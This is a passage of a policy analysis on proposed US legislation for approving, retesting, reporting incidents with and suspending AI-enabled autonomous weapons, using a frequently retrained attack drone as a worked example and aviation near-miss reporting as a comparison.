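### The three-year rule in the Coons–Reed bill

The U.S. Senate bill from Coons and Reed would make each approval expire after three years. This includes approval for development, so a weapon that took five years to develop would need a second development review during that time.

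When a fielded weapon's approval expires, officials must review the weapon "as if it had not been deployed". This could mean that soldiers must stop using it until the review ends, or only that reviewers must apply the same standard as for a new weapon. The bill also requires reviews of weapons that the Pentagon's directive had exempted, unless the bill's own exceptions cover them. It sets no timetable for these reviews. If the Pentagon did them all in one year, the approvals would all expire three years later.

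A "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon also counts as approved. Without this rule, officials might have to repeat a review because a factory changed its battery supplier. But the bill doesn't define "substantially similar" or specify who decides. A buyer may see a drone with a retrained model as the same product, even though the model determines what the drone attacks.

The wording does set one useful limit by requiring a variant to resemble a weapon that officials actually reviewed. On a strict reading, if version 2 counts as approved only because it resembles version 1, an army would have to compare version 3 with version 1, because version 2 was never reviewed.

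Changes that need no new approval may still need tests. The bill provides for new tests of the whole weapon when changes to its "state transition matrix" require them. This matrix lists the weapon's modes and what switches it between them. But retraining a recognition model usually doesn't change the matrix. For most other changes, the Pentagon's test director would decide what testing is appropriate. The service that owns the weapon would monitor whether it needs more, so it would have to volunteer information that could delay its own weapon.

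### A drone with a new model every two weeks

Suppose an army has approved a drone that searches farmland for armoured vehicles and that nobody can call back after launch. Engineers retrain its recognition model every two weeks, producing 78 versions over a three-year approval. Under the Coons–Reed bill, the army could argue that all 78 are similar variants.

| Approach | Versions that reach soldiers in a year | Main weakness |
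|---|---|---|
| Full review of every version | One or two | Soldiers use an old model |
| Review only when measured performance shifts | Up to 26 | The test may not include what has changed in the war |
| Approval of the update process | Up to 26 | Engineers may follow the process and still produce a bad model |

Full review is too slow for this schedule. The high-tier test plan described earlier takes 30 working weeks, during which the engineers would produce 15 more versions. Even the low-tier plan takes three weeks. Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose the enemy starts hiding vehicles among farm machinery, and the old model's wrong attacks rise from 1 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000. An army that makes 1,000 attacks a month would make 19 extra wrong attacks each month it waited for a better model.

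If the army reviews a weapon again only when its performance changes, it needs a reliable way to measure that performance. Testers could keep a large library of difficult recorded scenes that the engineers never see, and run each new version on 3,000 randomly chosen scenes. If the approved version gets 1 percent wrong, an equally good version will make about 30 errors. Testers might order a review at 42 or more. An equally good version would reach that number about 2 percent of the time, so the army would conduct roughly one unnecessary review every two years. A version with twice the error rate would trigger a review more than 99 percent of the time, but one with an error rate 20 percent higher would do so only about 18 percent of the time.

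The alarm also depends on what is in the library, so it would give no warning about sheds if the library was recorded before the Russians built their metal shells. An average can also hide a serious problem, since a model might get better at recognising tanks but worse at recognising ambulances. Testers therefore need a separate limit for each kind of object that the drone must never attack, and new scenes from the front every month.

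Under the last approach, officials would approve a written procedure instead of each model. The procedure would state which data engineers may use and which tests every version must pass. It would forbid some changes, such as adding a new class of target. Engineers would have to try each version on a few drones first and be able to restore the old one. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts similar plans for some medical software. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application.

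But an army may never learn what its drone hit, whereas doctors often find out later whether a scan really showed a tumour. The procedure would therefore need a way to check results, perhaps using a second drone to film a sample of attacks.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to write procedures for "rapidly fielding" weapons and targeting software after material changes to their software, models, data or setting. It would also require timelines for periodic review. The Pentagon would decide which changes are material and how often reviews take place.

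Approving the procedure seems best for this drone, with the library test included and a full review once a year or whenever the army adds a target or a type of terrain. For a drone that searches for people, a full review of every version is easier to defend, because a small change in how the model classifies a raised arm could kill a surrendering soldier.

Target-recommendation software may change just as often if it relies on a commercial model. Another section of the House text sets a goal of putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. For the high-tier tests of such software, ten analysts would need about a month just to establish the correct answers. The House text keeps the existing testing rules in force, so those rules may take precedence over the deadline, but testers could also test less to meet it.

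### What counts as an incident

The House text would also create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents. An incident is any event in which an AI system does one of the following:

- causes unintended harm
- operates outside its approved limits
- makes a mission or the system's own performance materially worse in real or realistic conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm

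The last of these is a near miss, so the programme would require a report even if a supervisor stopped, in time, an interceptor that had locked on to an airliner. The definition also covers a drone that correctly identifies a rifle and kills the farmer carrying it, because the harm is unintended even though nothing malfunctioned. The danger levels in the Coons–Reed bill leave that case out. But the programme covers only AI systems, so it might not cover an outdated database that people consult directly, like the one reportedly behind the school strike in Minab.

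If recommendation software produces 100 wrong targets in every 1,000 and staff have to report each one they reject, they will soon stop writing useful reports. It would be better to require reports only for dangerous errors, such as a hospital recommended as a target, and for errors that someone caught by luck after the normal check had failed.

The House text requires "prompt reporting" but sets no deadline and doesn't specify who must report. The Pentagon should probably require reports from the crew, their commander and whoever assesses the strike, because each sees a different part of it. The Pentagon could also have weapons send their records automatically whenever a supervisor presses stop.

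### The House programme, the Senate repository and aviation

An official chosen by the defense secretary would sort each report in the House Armed Services Committee programme into one of three levels. An incident that needs a department-wide response requires a written plan for fixing the problem, and someone must confirm that the fixes are in place before the military continues using the system. If a programme-level response is enough, the official coordinates whatever seems appropriate, such as new tests or limits on use. The text requires no particular response to local incidents.

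The top level is close to an automatic suspension, but it requires proof only that the fixes are in place, not that they work. The requirement also applies to the measures in the plan "if any", so a plan with no measures might not interrupt use at all. Because the text gives no criteria for the levels, an official who wants to avoid a pause can call the incident a programme matter.

The Senate committee's defence bill would create the repository of failures and near misses mentioned earlier, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* calls a "centralized incident reporting repository". The Arms Control Association's account of it doesn't mention levels of response. A repository can reveal that several units have had the same problem, which no single unit would know, but it can protect other units only if someone has to act on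 the data.

Another section of the U.S. Senate committee's bill requires large AI contractors to notify the Pentagon of certain incidents. The defense secretary would then have seven days to inform both Armed Services committees. These notices could cover problems that a company finds in its own laboratory and that soldiers would never see.

Aviation shows why reports of near misses are worth collecting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US government set up a national reporting system in 1976, and NASA runs it because pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA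 removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, unless it involves an accident or a crime.

The House programme includes part of this. Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment "on the basis of that report alone". This protects them less than pilots, because a superior could still justify punishment by citing the report together with another complaint, and nothing in the text guarantees that the reporter's name will be kept secret. The reports would also go to a Pentagon official rather than an outside body like NASA.

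A more basic difference is that a pilot who nearly crashes was in danger and knows it, while a drone crew may never find out that it nearly attacked a family. The family cannot use the House programme's protected channel. Letting aid groups and local officials file reports would bring in some of these cases, but also false claims that somebody would have to check.

### Who can suspend a weapon

A supervisor can stop one weapon, and a commander can usually stop one unit from using that type of weapon. If the fault is in shared software, someone also needs the power to stop every weapon that runs it. The Coons–Reed bill requires a way for operators to switch off a system that behaves wrongly, but it names no official who can suspend the whole type.

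That official needs to act before the cause is certain. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, US regulators let the model keep flying with new instructions for pilots. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157. The regulators grounded the model three days later, after most other countries had done so.

Suspending a weapon can also lead to deaths. If a crew switches off a ship's close-in gun because of a suspected fault, the ship loses its last defence against missiles. For defensive weapons, restricting use before suspending them may be better, for example by returning to the previous software or keeping the weapon away from air routes. An attack drone is easier to suspend because the army using it can often wait or use something else.

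Any commander should be able to suspend a weapon locally without asking permission. An official outside the service should be able to suspend all weapons of that type, and only someone more senior should be able to overrule that official, and only in writing. A commander under attack may then lose the use of a weapon because of a fault that turns out to be harmless. A short deadline for confirming or lifting each suspension would limit how long the commander goes without it.

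### Signs that the system is failing

A clean record is reassuring only if we would expect some incidents given the weapon's use and error rate. An army that makes 10,000 attacks a year with a 1 percent error rate should expect about 100 wrong attacks. If it has no reports of any, either the weapon is far better than its tests suggested or people are not reporting errors. A weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 that makes only 60 attacks a year has a 94 percent chance of making no wrong attacks that year, so a clean record would be normal.

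A unit that reports as many accidents as near misses is probably leaving most of its near misses unreported. American aviation, by comparison, has roughly 100,000 confidential safety reports a year and somewhat more than a thousand civil aircraft accidents.

A reviewer should also be suspicious if every update is labeled "minor". If even one update in twenty deserved a full review, the chance that none of 78 updates did would be about 2 percent. The reviewer could check by running the same tests on the current version and the originally approved one.

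Congress could make some of these checks itself. The House programme's yearly reports would give the number of incidents at each level, so a committee could see whether officials were classifying nearly every incident as local. Separate reports every six months would list the systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. The House text of December 8 also has a section on the availability of the test office's annual reports, which the Pentagon has removed from its website. If the Pentagon renews every approval for years and never restricts a weapon, Congress should ask for the test results behind a few of the renewals.
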